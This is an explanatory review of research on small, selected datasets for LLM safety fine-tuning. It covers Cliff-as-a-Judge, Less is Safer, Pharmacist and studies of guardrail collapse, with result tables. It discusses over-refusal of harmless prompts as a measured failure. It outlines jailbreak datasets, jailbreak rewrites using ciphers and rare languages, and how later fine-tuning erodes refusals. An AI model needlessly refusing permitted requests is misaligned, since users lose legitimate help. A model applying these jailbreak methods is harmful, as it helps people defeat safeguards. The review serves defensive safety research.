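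This result supports the idea that a small change can restore refusal, so a small dataset might be enough to produce that change. It does not show that the prompts with the steepest cliffs make the best training data. The researchers do not recommend switching off heads as a practical fix, because the same heads may serve other tasks and models can partly compensate for missing components.

Cliff-as-a-Judge gives each prompt a misalignment score:

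misalignment score = refusal score at the plateau − refusal score at the end

It then keeps the highest-scoring prompts, up to the number the developer wants. The paper defines the plateau as an average in one place and a maximum in another, which could change the ranking when the score fluctuates during the reasoning.

Here are four prompts with invented values:

| Prompt | Plateau | End | Misalignment score |
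|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the model refuses | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Harmful, and the model registers this but answers | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Harmful but well disguised, and the model answers | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Harmless but labeled harmful, and the model hesitates, then answers | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If it can select only one example, the method takes the second prompt. Ranking by harmful rate could tie the second and third prompts, since the model might answer both every time. Cliff-as-a-Judge selects the second because the model already has the information it needs to refuse. Such a prompt is probably hard as measured by harmful rate but easy to fix by training. The drawback is that the method tends to pass over disguises the model does not detect, and these may be the attacks it most needs to learn about.

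If the method selects two examples, it also picks the mislabeled one. A request that sounds alarming but is harmless can produce a high plateau, followed by a correct decision to answer. If the safe target for that request is a refusal, training on it teaches over-refusal. Ranking by harmful rate has the same weakness when judges wrongly flag the answers, but this method can fail because of a wrong label in the pool, without any judge error.

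### Seven hundred examples against forty thousand

The researchers took 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak's training set and compared four ways of using them to train the distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B models:

- training on the whole pool
- keeping the prompts that keyword matching marked as unsafe cases
- keeping the prompts for which Llama Guard found the model's output unsafe
- keeping the 700 prompts with the highest misalignment scores

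The table gives attack success rates as percentages. JailbreakBench, unlike the WildJailbreak test, consists of plain requests.

| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| Whole pool | 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Picked by keyword | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
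| Picked by judge | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Picked by probe | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes the models trained on 700 examples as comparable in safety to those trained on the whole pool. That is fair if safety is measured as improvement from the starting point. The 700 examples, less than 2% of the pool, produced 92% and 93% of the whole pool's improvement on JailbreakBench, and 76% and 86% on WildJailbreak.

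The paper's claim is generous when judged by how many attacks still work. After training on the 700 selected examples, twice as many attacks succeeded against the 8B model on JailbreakBench as after training on the whole pool. Three times as many succeeded against the 7B model on JailbreakBench and the 8B model on WildJailbreak, and six times as many against the 7B model on WildJailbreak. A developer who already has the 40,000 examples would give up a good deal of safety to save training time. The paper's introduction also states that the method brings attack success below 5%, which is true of only one of the four results.

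Chance could explain some of these gaps. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 prompts from JailbreakBench and 250 from WildJailbreak, which are common sizes. If the tests here were about that large, 2.5% against 5.0% on JailbreakBench would be a difference of two or three prompts. On WildJailbreak, 1.0% against 6.0% would mean two or three successful attacks against 15, which is too large a difference to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts.

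Each model was trained for one pass over its examples in batches of four, so the whole pool gave 10,000 weight updates and the 700 examples gave 175. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of fewer prompts from the effect of less training. Several more passes over the 700 examples might have closed part of the gap and would have taken little extra compute.

### Mining by failure

The 5,616 examples picked by the judge provide this study's most direct test of training on prompts that the model fails. The judge only sorts outputs into safe and unsafe, so the method is cruder than the ranking by harmful rate that Gupta and colleagues later used, but both select prompts that the model fails.

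The judge's selection worked well on the 7B model, where attack success was 1.5% and 1.8% on the two tests, close to the 1.0% on both with the whole pool. It did less well on the 8B model, where 6.5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, compared with 2.0% with the whole pool. Averaged over the four results, attack success was 3.5% with the judge's selection and 1.6% with the whole pool. The discarded prompts, on which the judge had found nothing wrong, therefore seem to have helped, unless the difference came from the longer training.

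The results may be uneven because the researchers picked prompts that the 7B model failed on and used them for both models. Different models fail on different prompts, so this selection would have suited the 8B model less well. The paper gives a single count of 5,616 prompts for both models and names only the 7B model in its training details.

Keyword matching selected 21,566 prompts, more than half the pool and nearly four times as many as the judge. It probably counted many safe responses as unsafe because they contained no stock refusal. It therefore did little to isolate hard prompts, but training on its selection gave an average attack success rate of 2.8%, lower than training on the judge's.

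Average attack success rose at each step as the training set shrank, from 1.6% with the whole pool to 5.0% with the 700 examples picked by the probe. Each method used a different number of examples, so the comparison cannot show which selects best. The strongest evidence for the probe comes from the 8B model, where its 700 examples did about as well as the judge's 5,616. On the 7B model, however, attacks succeeded two to three times as often with the probe's selection as with the judge's.

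The two selections probably overlap. A prompt with a steep cliff ends with a low refusal score, which means the model usually answers it, so most of the 700 would also count as failures. The probe-based selection also requires that the model detect the harm before the score drops. Comparing the 700 with 700 chosen at random from the judge's 5,616 would show whether this requirement helps.

The probe takes much less compute to run than a judge, with under a million parameters instead of billions. Both methods still require the model to reason through all 40,000 prompts, or about 57 for each one that Cliff-as-a-Judge keeps. The probe also needs the model's hidden states, so outside researchers cannot use it on a model that is available only through a company's interface.

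### No random seven hundred

The study has no control using 700 randomly chosen prompts from the same pool, so it cannot show that the probe contributed to the result.

Experiments on another reasoning model suggest that a random sample could do very well. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each, then on ten examples sampled from each. Safety in the table is the average share of safe responses on JailbreakBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model did not refuse. All figures are percentages.

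| Training data | Examples | Average safety | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5 | 49.8 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3 | 51.8 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4 | 49.2 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4 | 43.8 |

Ten examples from STAR-1 made the model as safe on these tests as all 1,000 did. Yong and Bach found something similar when they retrained s1.1-7B with 50 random STAR-1 examples added to its original 1,000 science and reasoning examples. The retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability.

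These experiments are only a rough substitute for the missing control. s1.1-7B started as a chat model that already refused about 97% of plain harmful requests, so a few examples may have been enough to restore what reasoning training had weakened. DeepSeek's distilled models started from base versions that had little refusal behavior to recover. Xie and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times that of *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* and made five passes over the data. Even so, ten sampled examples can raise safety by 50 to 60 points, so a low attack success rate after training on 700 selected ones is weak evidence for the selection method.

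### No test of over-refusal

The study also doesn't report how often the trained models refuse harmless requests. Gupta and colleagues did report this, and it changed how their results should be interpreted.

Results from Xie and colleagues show how many refusals of harmless prompts could be hidden. s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts at first, but about 70% after training on ten STAR-1 examples. The R1-ACT results suggest that this is partly because small samples can leave out harmless requests. The full R1-ACT dataset includes them and trains the model to assess each request, while the sample of ten happened to contain only harmful ones. The model refused 19% of the harmless prompts after training on the full dataset and 56% after training on the sample.

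Cliff-as-a-Judge could cause the same problem because it leaves out most harmless prompts, whose refusal scores stay low throughout and so have no cliff. The paper describes its pool as plain and disguised attacks and does not mention WildJailbreak's benign parts. If the 40,000 examples did include some benign prompts, the selection would have removed most of them, and training on the 700 might cause more over-refusal than training on the whole pool. If they did not, every model in the comparison was trained only on attacks, and some of the fall in attack success may come from a general tendency to refuse.

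### A small gain in reasoning ability

The researchers also tested whether safety training made the models less capable, using two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge covers school science. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training data | MMLU-Pro, 8B | MMLU-Pro, 7B | ARC-Challenge, 8B | ARC-Challenge, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 45.4 | 40.7 | 41.8 |
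| Whole pool | 40.7 | 42.9 | 41.3 | 39.9 |
| Picked by keyword | 40.8 | 43.4 | 40.9 | 40.8 |
| Picked by judge | 40.8 | 43.7 | 40.5 | 40.4 |
| Picked by probe | 41.7 | 44.7 | 41.4 | 41.2 |

The models trained on 700 examples scored highest of the trained models in every column. On MMLU-Pro they lost 1.0 and 0.7 points, while the models trained on the whole pool lost 2.0 and 2.5. If the researchers used all of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions, the advantage on the 7B model is larger than chance would usually produce, and the advantage on the 8B model is borderline. ARC-Challenge is a much smaller test, so the differences there could easily be luck.

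The advantage probably comes from training less, regardless of which prompts are used. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 examples from DirectRefusal, its reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of examples grew. Training on 700 random examples from WildJailbreak would also have taken only 175 updates and might have preserved the model's abilities just as well.

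Training on the whole pool may also harm the models' abilities more than multiple-choice tests show. The paper does not name a separate source for its safe targets, so they were probably WildJailbreak's own GPT-3.5 responses. When Jiang and colleagues trained the same two models on such responses, performance suffered much more on tasks that need long reasoning. The 8B model fell from 86.6% to 70.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, in addition to the drop in coding scores. If the whole pool did similar damage here, the case for a small dataset is stronger than the table suggests, and rests more on preserving ability than on matching safety.

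## 2,400 examples chosen for coverage in Less is Safer

Cliff-as-a-Judge can miss whole kinds of attack that the model does not recognize. Researchers at Beijing Normal University and Tencent built Less is Safer, a small dataset from November 2026, to cover as many kinds of risk as possible. They did not check whether the model to be trained fails on the prompts. Half of the 2,400 examples are harmful requests picked from a larger pool, and the other half are harmless requests that look harmful. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* reports that training on these examples gives a better balance between safety and over-refusal than training on datasets up to 100 times larger.

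### Features inside a model

Measuring breadth requires a list of the things a prompt can be about. The researchers got theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, give a typical form:

z = ReLU(xW), x̂ = zWᵀ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

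Here *x* is the hidden state, *z* is the longer list, *W* is a learned matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss is small when the list contains enough information to rebuild the hidden state as x̂. The second part is small when few entries are active at once.

Researchers call each entry a feature. Because so few are active on any one token, a feature often responds to a single recognizable thing, such as biological weapons or question marks. Less is Safer uses LlamaScope, a public autoencoder with 131,072 features for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. About 50 features are active on each token, and a feature counts as active on a prompt if it is active on at least one token. On safety-related text, the features account for only 73% of the variation in the hidden states, so a selection method based on them leaves out the rest.

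### Which features count as safety-related

The researchers compared how often each feature is active in a safety dataset and in Alpaca, the set of general instructions. If the two shares of prompts are p₁ and p₂, the feature's score is the difference in log-odds:

score = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

A tiny constant keeps the formula defined when a share is zero. A feature active on 2% of the safety prompts and 0.1% of the general ones scores 3.0, while one active on 60% and 50% scores 0.4. Ranking by log-odds therefore places rare features high if they are much more common in safety data than in general data, whereas a simple difference in percentages would rank them low.

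The method counts any feature with a positive score as safety-related, so a feature only has to be slightly more common in the safety data. Of the 77,291 features active on the harmful pool, 54,390 qualify. The researchers judged 40 of the 50 highest-scoring features to be about safety, but when they had a language model read the features' descriptions, it labeled only 7,509 of the 54,390 as safety-related. Many of the others probably qualify because prompts in the pool are longer than Alpaca's or contain more role play. The method's "safety coverage" is therefore closer to general variety in subject and wording.

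### New features per word

The selection rule is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step without planning ahead. It picks the prompt with the highest value of:

(safety-related features not yet covered) / (number of words in the prompt)

It then marks those features as covered, recalculates and repeats. Here are four invented prompts:

| Prompt | Words | Features | New per word, step 1 | New per word, step 2 |
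|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | fraud, loopholes, accountability | 0.30 | already picked |
| B | 100 | fraud, loopholes, weapons, protest, role play | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| C | 8 | fraud, loopholes | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 12 | weapons, protest | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The rule picks A first. C then adds no new features, so the rule picks D next. A and D together cover five of the six features in 22 words. If the rule didn't divide by length, it would pick B and then A, which cover all six features in 110 words. Long prompts activate more features, so without that division the rule would fill the dataset with long prompts, many of which are jailbreaks.

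In the real pool, a 17-word question about getting away with corporate fraud ranked eighth. A 212-word prompt asking for an algorithm to justify violent protests ranked last, because it is mostly background and repeats its request three times.

Selection by coverage takes little compute. At the reported speed of 10.7 milliseconds per prompt, one graphics card could process the whole pool in under four minutes. Ranking by harmful rate takes far more compute and has to be redone for each model. The rule also improves coverage as intended. The selected 1,200 harmful prompts cover 91.7% of the features that the language model labeled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random 1,200.

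### The TRIDENT pool

The harmful prompts come from TRIDENT (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a pair of datasets built for variety. An uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B generated scenarios in 14 areas of harm, then characters who might appear in them, such as a manipulative hacker, and finally harmful requests in each character's voice. A classifier removed requests it labeled safe, and a similarity check removed near-duplicates, which left 26,311 requests in TRIDENT-Core.

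TRIDENT-Edge has 18,773 requests and adds jailbreaks. The researchers rewrote requests with six methods, including ciphers, computer code and translation into less common languages. For each request, a randomly chosen rewrite replaced the original if it jailbroke Llama-3.1-8B. The pool Less is Safer draws on was therefore already partly filtered for hard prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe target responses for both datasets, and neither includes harmless requests.

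Wu and colleagues also tested whether variety helps. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 random examples from TRIDENT-Core and, in a separate run, on 3,000 chosen for their similar wording. Across seven tests, the average attack success rate was 12% with the random set and 19% with the similar set, counting only responses with the highest harm rating. Selection by coverage assumes that a dataset broader than a random sample does better still, which this experiment did not test.

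### Harmless prompts from several models

The other half of Less is Safer began as 1,200 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which the researchers chose with the same coverage rule. They then made each prompt look more dangerous, using a scheme adapted from one that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, had used to produce 16,000 such prompts. It has four roles:

- A generator rewrites the prompt so that it sounds riskier but remains harmless.
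- A guard model labels the rewrite. If the label is "safe", the rewrite is too easy and goes back to the generator.
- A judge decides whether the rewrite has become truly harmful. If it has, the generator gets the judge's reason and tries again.
- A response writer answers the accepted prompt, helping with the harmless part and warning about or declining the rest.

One prompt began as a question about covering skin imperfections. The guard rated a version about stage makeup for a theater performance as too innocent. The judge rejected a version about hiding fresh marks on the wrists from a teacher because answering it would help conceal self-harm. The accepted version is about how to cover scratches from a broken bracelet so that nobody mistakes them for a sign of danger. The target response gives makeup advice and a crisis line number.

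The four roles provide less independent checking than their number suggests, because Gemini 3.0 Flash was the generator, the judge and the response writer. As judge, it was told to accept ambiguous prompts. The guard, Qwen3Guard, only classifies prompts by risk, so the pipeline never tests whether a chat model refuses them. FalseReject, by contrast, kept a prompt only if at least one of several models refused it. Still, a professional content reviewer who read 200 of the finished prompts judged 91% to be harmless and likely to trigger a refusal. At that rate, roughly 100 of the 1,200 are either plainly harmful or too obviously harmless to be useful.

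### The main comparison

The researchers trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base, on each dataset with identical settings. They had first fine-tuned the Llama model on Alpaca so that it could follow instructions but had no safety training. They also trained on 2,400 random examples from each large dataset.

The table shows the average share of harmful prompts answered harmfully (six test sets from four benchmarks), the average share of harmless prompts refused (five benchmarks) and the researchers' combined score, F1. All figures are percentages, and lower is better except for F1.

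| Training data | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused | Llama: F1 | Qwen: harmful answered | Qwen: harmless refused | Qwen: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 4.38 | 27.73 | 82.32 | 9.73 | 15.87 | 87.09 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, 19,000 | 1.97 | 49.16 | 66.96 | 2.75 | 40.35 | 73.95 |
| TRIDENT-Core, 26,000 | 2.52 | 50.70 | 65.48 | 3.92 | 37.37 | 75.83 |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 | 10.75 | 28.52 | 79.38 | 10.12 | 28.46 | 79.67 |
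| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.26 | 52.05 | 64.34 | 5.06 | 35.36 | 76.91 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 3.07 | 47.82 | 67.84 | 4.23 | 35.27 | 77.25 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.74 | 36.83 | 71.46 | 10.22 | 33.16 | 76.63 |

Less is Safer has the highest F1 on both models, but it beats TRIDENT only because models trained on it refuse fewer harmless prompts. Both full TRIDENT datasets produced safer models, and so did random samples from them. The gap is wide on the jailbreaks in S-Eval, one of the safety benchmarks. Against the Llama model, 12.5% of them succeeded after training on Less is Safer and 7.3% after training on all of TRIDENT-Edge. Against the Qwen model, the rates were 26.2% and 8.8%. On S-Eval's plain requests, the Qwen model gave harmful answers 16.3% of the time with Less is Safer and 2.5% with TRIDENT-Edge.

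TRIDENT contains no harmless prompts, so it is easy to beat on over-refusal. WildJailbreak is a fairer comparison because about half of its prompts are harmless. The Llama model trained on the Less is Safer examples gave less than half as many harmful answers as the one trained on WildJailbreak, and the Qwen model refused far fewer harmless prompts than its WildJailbreak counterpart.

The lead over WildJailbreak on the Llama model, however, depends on the FalseReject benchmark, where the model refused 10.5% of harmless prompts after training on Less is Safer and 48.7% after training on WildJailbreak. The over-refusal half of Less is Safer follows FalseReject's recipe, so the benchmark resembles its training data. On XSTest, which people wrote by hand, the result is reversed, and the model refused 34.8% of harmless prompts after training on Less is Safer and 6.4% after WildJailbreak. Without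 FalseReject in the average, WildJailbreak would lead on the Llama model, with an F1 of about 82 against 79, while Less is Safer would still lead by about two points on the Qwen model.

Small changes to the method also affected the results on the Llama model. Selecting prompts using only the features that a language model had labeled as safety-related lowered F1 from 82.3 to 74.4. Retraining the autoencoder on safety text gave 79.4, the same as WildJailbreak. On the Qwen model, both variants stayed within about a point of the original and well ahead of WildJailbreak, so the evidence for Less is Safer is much stronger there.

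Using the same settings for every dataset removes one source of unfairness, but the researchers tuned those settings on 2,400 examples, and the larger datasets might have done better with settings tuned for them. The researchers also trained on WildJailbreak without the general instructions that its makers mixed in.

Training on Less is Safer took 0.99 GPU-hours, compared with 11.5 for TRIDENT and 289 for WildJailbreak. The larger figures are based on each dataset's original recipe, with seven passes over TRIDENT and 300,000 general examples added to WildJailbreak. Training on Less is Safer slightly reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's general ability, by between one and two points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and about two points on grade-school math. The losses with TRIDENT-Edge were roughly the same.

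### What 2,400 random examples can do

Whether a small random sample is enough depends on the pool it comes from. Less is Safer defines recall as 100% minus the average share of harmful prompts that a model answers harmfully. On the Llama model, recall was 97.74% with 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge and 98.03% with all 19,000. For TRIDENT-Core, the figures were 96.93% and 97.48%. Most of TRIDENT was therefore unnecessary on these tests, even though the smaller samples were chosen at random.

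With WildJailbreak, by contrast, training on the full dataset worked better than training on the random sample. Recall rose from 82.26% to 89.25% and over-refusal fell, in line with the gains that WildTeaming had found from larger mixtures. One likely reason is that a model trained on TRIDENT only has to learn to decline, which it can do quickly, while a model trained on WildJailbreak also has to learn to tell a jailbreak from a harmless prompt in the same style. The wording of the target responses could matter too.

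On the Qwen model, however, recall with WildJailbreak was 89.78% for the random sample and 89.88% for the full dataset. Using 110 times as much data made almost no difference to safety, though it reduced over-refusal by nearly five points. With TRIDENT-Edge, the full dataset cut harmful answers from 5.1% to 2.8%. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset.

### What the coverage rule adds

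None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the selection rule, because the random samples lack the over-refusal half that Less is Safer includes. To test the rule, the researchers trained the Llama model on five sets of 1,200 examples, each chosen from TRIDENT-Core by a different method. K-means groups prompts by meaning and takes representative ones from each group. The lowest-coverage method picks prompts that add as few features as possible. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully, and the last column gives the average across all six test sets.

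| Selection | S-Eval jailbreaks | S-Eval plain | SALAD-Bench jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench plain | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.3 | 8.0 | 19.7 | 3.5 | 13.1 |
| Lowest coverage | 26.4 | 6.8 | 21.8 | 2.3 | 13.2 |
| K-means | 24.4 | 7.5 | 17.8 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| Greedy | 16.9 | 9.3 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 10.9 |
| Greedy, adjusted for length | 17.3 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The length-adjusted rule cut harmful answers by about a third compared with random selection, which is a proper control. Without the adjustment, the greedy rule did well on jailbreaks but worse than random selection on plain requests. The researchers had expected this because the unadjusted rule tends to select long prompts.

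The lowest-coverage set and the random set were almost equally safe on average, and the lowest-coverage set was safer on three of the six test sets. If coverage made the difference, a set built to avoid it should have done clearly worse than a random one. The researchers read the lowest-coverage set's poor result as support for coverage, but it could equally mean that the greedy sets benefit from something else, such as short, dense prompts or unusual ones.

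The test also doesn't measure over-refusal, which could account for some of the improvement. The researchers chose a low learning rate for the test partly because it brought out differences between datasets, and they had tuned the rate on some of the same benchmarks.

With the ordinary settings and 2,400 examples, the coverage rule's advantage nearly disappears. Training on 2,400 harmful prompts that the rule selected from TRIDENT-Edge gave a recall of 97.91%, compared with 97.74% for 2,400 random prompts from the same pool. Over-refusal was higher with the selected prompts, at 56.5% compared with 52.1%. The paper does not report a run combining 1,200 random TRIDENT-Edge prompts with the existing over-refusal half, which would show how much the rule contributes to the finished dataset.

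Better evidence for coverage comes from a study that used features to write new examples instead of selecting existing ones. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), researchers looked for safety-related features that a sample of WildJailbreak did not activate. They had a language model write prompts about those subjects and kept the prompts that activated the intended feature. They then trained Qwen3-8B on general instructions plus different safety data and tested it on WildJailbreak's test prompts:

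| Safety data | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 from WildJailbreak | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 120,000 from WildJailbreak | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak and 4,000 written without target features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak and 4,000 written for missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

With the gaps in feature coverage filled, training on 8,000 examples came close to the result with 120,000. Using the same number of synthetic examples written without target features did not, so the choice of subjects mattered. As with Less is Safer, the whole gain came from fewer refusals, and attacks succeeded slightly more often. Feature coverage may help a model learn what it can answer more than what it should decline.

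Selecting data for coverage has also worked well outside safety. Li and colleagues found that the share of relevant features a dataset activates correlates with the trained model's performance (r = 0.95). A model trained on 2,000 synthetic examples, written to fill gaps in coverage, followed general instructions about as well as one trained on 300,000 examples.

### Each half alone

The researchers also trained the Llama model on 2,400 examples of a single kind:

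| Training data | Harmful answered | Harmless refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 4.38% | 27.73% | 82.32 |
| Harmful prompts only | 2.09% | 56.48% | 60.26 |
| Harmless prompts only | 27.40% | 18.11% | 76.96 |

Adding harmless prompts halved over-refusal but raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.1% to 4.4%. Bianchi and colleagues had earlier found that over-refusal rose when they added only red-team prompts.

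Training on the harmless half also changed how the model handles attacks. About 65% of the target responses in that half end with a hope that the answer helps. After training on both halves, the model ended 20% of its safe answers to S-Eval jailbreaks the same way, while a model trained only on the harmful half never did. The model trained on both had learned to accept the legitimate part of a request and decline the rest, even when the request was a jailbreak. For one prompt about a novel with an illegal underground fight, it gave advice on writing the scene and added a caution about violence. Answering this way makes the model more useful, but it can go wrong more easily than a plain refusal, which may be why more jailbreaks succeeded than with TRIDENT.

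### What one score hides

F1 combines recall with a second quantity that the paper calls precision, which is 100% minus the average share of harmless prompts refused:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Precision normally means the share of refused prompts that are harmful, which differs from the definition used here. Under the usual definition, the Llama model would have an F1 of 85.6 with Less is Safer and 79.3 with TRIDENT-Edge, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and counting every safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal. This would reduce the lead of Less is Safer from 15 points to 6.

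F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Nearly all of these models have high recall and much lower precision, so their ranking depends mostly on how often they refuse harmless prompts. For the Llama model trained on TRIDENT-Edge, reducing refusals of harmless prompts by one percentage point would raise F1 almost four times as much as reducing answers to harmful prompts by one point. This is why the model trained on only the harmless half of Less is Safer scores ten points higher than the one trained on all of TRIDENT-Edge (76.96 against 66.96), even though it answers 27% of harmful prompts instead of 2%.

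A simple average has a similar problem. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports an overall accuracy of 72.7% for the model trained only on harmful data and 70.7% for the one trained only on plain prompts, although the first over-refuses and the second is weak against jailbreaks. Both that paper and *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* report the separate rates beside the combined score, so readers can weigh them for themselves.

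That choice depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, points out that F1 is the equal-weight case of a more general measure. The separate rates allow a more direct calculation. On the Llama model, switching from Less is Safer to TRIDENT-Edge prevents 2.4 harmful answers per 100 harmful prompts and causes 21.4 extra refusals per 100 harmless ones. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the switch is worthwhile when a harmful answer is at least nine times as bad as a needless refusal. On the Qwen model, the threshold is 3.5 times.

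Both thresholds rise tenfold if harmless prompts of this kind are ten times as common as harmful ones. Even then, a developer mainly concerned about weapon instructions could reasonably prefer TRIDENT-Edge, while the developer of a general assistant would probably choose Less is Safer. The two-point difference in harmful answers on the Llama model is also the less certain part of the calculation, because when Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges, the rates of harmful answers varied substantially while over-refusal rates hardly changed.

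## Whether small safety sets survive later fine-tuning

The comparisons so far tested each model right after its safety training. Many models then go through more training that the original developer does not control. For example, a company may fine-tune an open model on its own support tickets, or pay a provider to do it. This further training can weaken refusals, so two safety datasets that give equal results at first may give different results after customers adapt the model.

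### How harmless data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on a customer's harmless data can also weaken safety training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of similar Alpaca requests, most of them for lists, such as three tips for staying healthy. The success rate of attacks on the model rose from zero to 56.3%, compared with 75.0% after training on 100 openly harmful examples.

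*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised attack success from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Random examples did about as much damage as examples picked for how strongly they conflicted with safety training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K, a set of ordinary math problems, also caused a substantial loss of safety, though a smaller one than training on harmful data.

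The ability to refuse seems to survive harmless fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues read the model's hidden states layer by layer and compared the scores of words that begin a refusal with those of words that begin an answer. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose in the later layers, but those of answering words rose more. Starting the response with a fixed refusal phrase halved attack success without retraining, and a few safety examples brought refusals back. These results fit the hypothesis that safety alignment is superficial.

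Later fine-tuning can also change which safety data looks best. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their safety-trained models on harmless instructions. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

| Safe targets | After safety training | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 49.3 | 74.8 |
| Stock refusal, "delay" variant | 31.0 | 71.3 |
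| The dataset's original responses | 46.5 | 63.8 |
| Natural response written for each prompt | 28.8 | 58.7 |

The "delay" variant beat the original, natural responses by about 15 points at first but trailed them by about 8 points later. The natural responses also held up poorly. On Mistral 7B, attack success with them rose from 10.5% to 70.1%.

In theory, small safety sets should hold up less well under later fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes an "elasticity" account, in which each training set pulls the model toward its own behavior with a force proportional to the set's size. Pretraining data vastly outnumbers safety data, so a model that is fine-tuned again tends to return to its pretrained behavior. On this account, shrinking the safety set weakens the only pull toward safe behavior, even if the smaller set does just as well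 when tested before the later fine-tuning.

### Selecting for durability in Pharmacist

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, select safety examples by how well their effect should survive a harmful customer. The method gives every example a weight and adjusts the weights by repeating four steps:

1. Start from a model that has trained briefly on the whole safety set.
2. Take one training step on a batch of safety examples, counting each according to its weight.
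3. Simulate an attack by taking a small step that makes harmful responses more likely.
4. Measure the loss on safe responses to a separate set of prompts, and change the weights to lower it.

In symbols, the method looks for the weights *w* that minimize:

f(θ(w) − α∇h(θ(w)))

Here θ(w) is the model after the weighted training step, *h* is its loss on harmful responses, *f* is its loss on safe ones and α is the size of the simulated attack. An example scores highly if training on it keeps safe responses likely after the attack. The score does not depend on whether the model fails on the prompt.

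Liu and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring of 11,604 examples from BeaverTails (43%) and trained Llama 2 7B on them. To simulate fine-tuning by a customer, they then trained the model on 1,000 more examples, mostly math problems, with a varying share of harmful ones. The table shows the attack success rate (%) on 1,000 test prompts after that second stage.

| Harmful share of customer data | Full set | Random 5,000 | Pharmacist 5,000 |
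|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 59.7 | 55.7 |
| 5% | 60.5 | 64.2 | 60.4 |
| 10% | 62.5 | 65.1 | 61.3 |
| 20% | 64.8 | 67.9 | 64.9 |
| 30% | 65.1 | 68.7 | 65.6 |
| Average | 62.1 | 65.1 | 61.6 |

The selected examples matched the full set and beat the random control by 3.5 points, in one of the few experiments to include both comparisons. But neither set protected the model well. Even after a customer fine-tuned it only on math problems, it answered more than half of the harmful prompts. On the other two models, the full set was safer than the selection, by 0.6 points on Gemma-2-9B and 3.5 on Qwen2.5-7B.

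The lead over random selection is consistent but sensitive to the choice of α. It appeared on all three models, and with each of five safety training methods on Llama 2 7B, where it ranged from 1.1 to 3.8 points. Liu and colleagues chose the value of α that gave an attack success rate of 61.3%. The five other values they tried, including zero, which removes the simulated attack, gave rates between 63.9% and 66.3%, about the same as with random examples. Some of the lead may therefore come from choosing α after seeing the scores.

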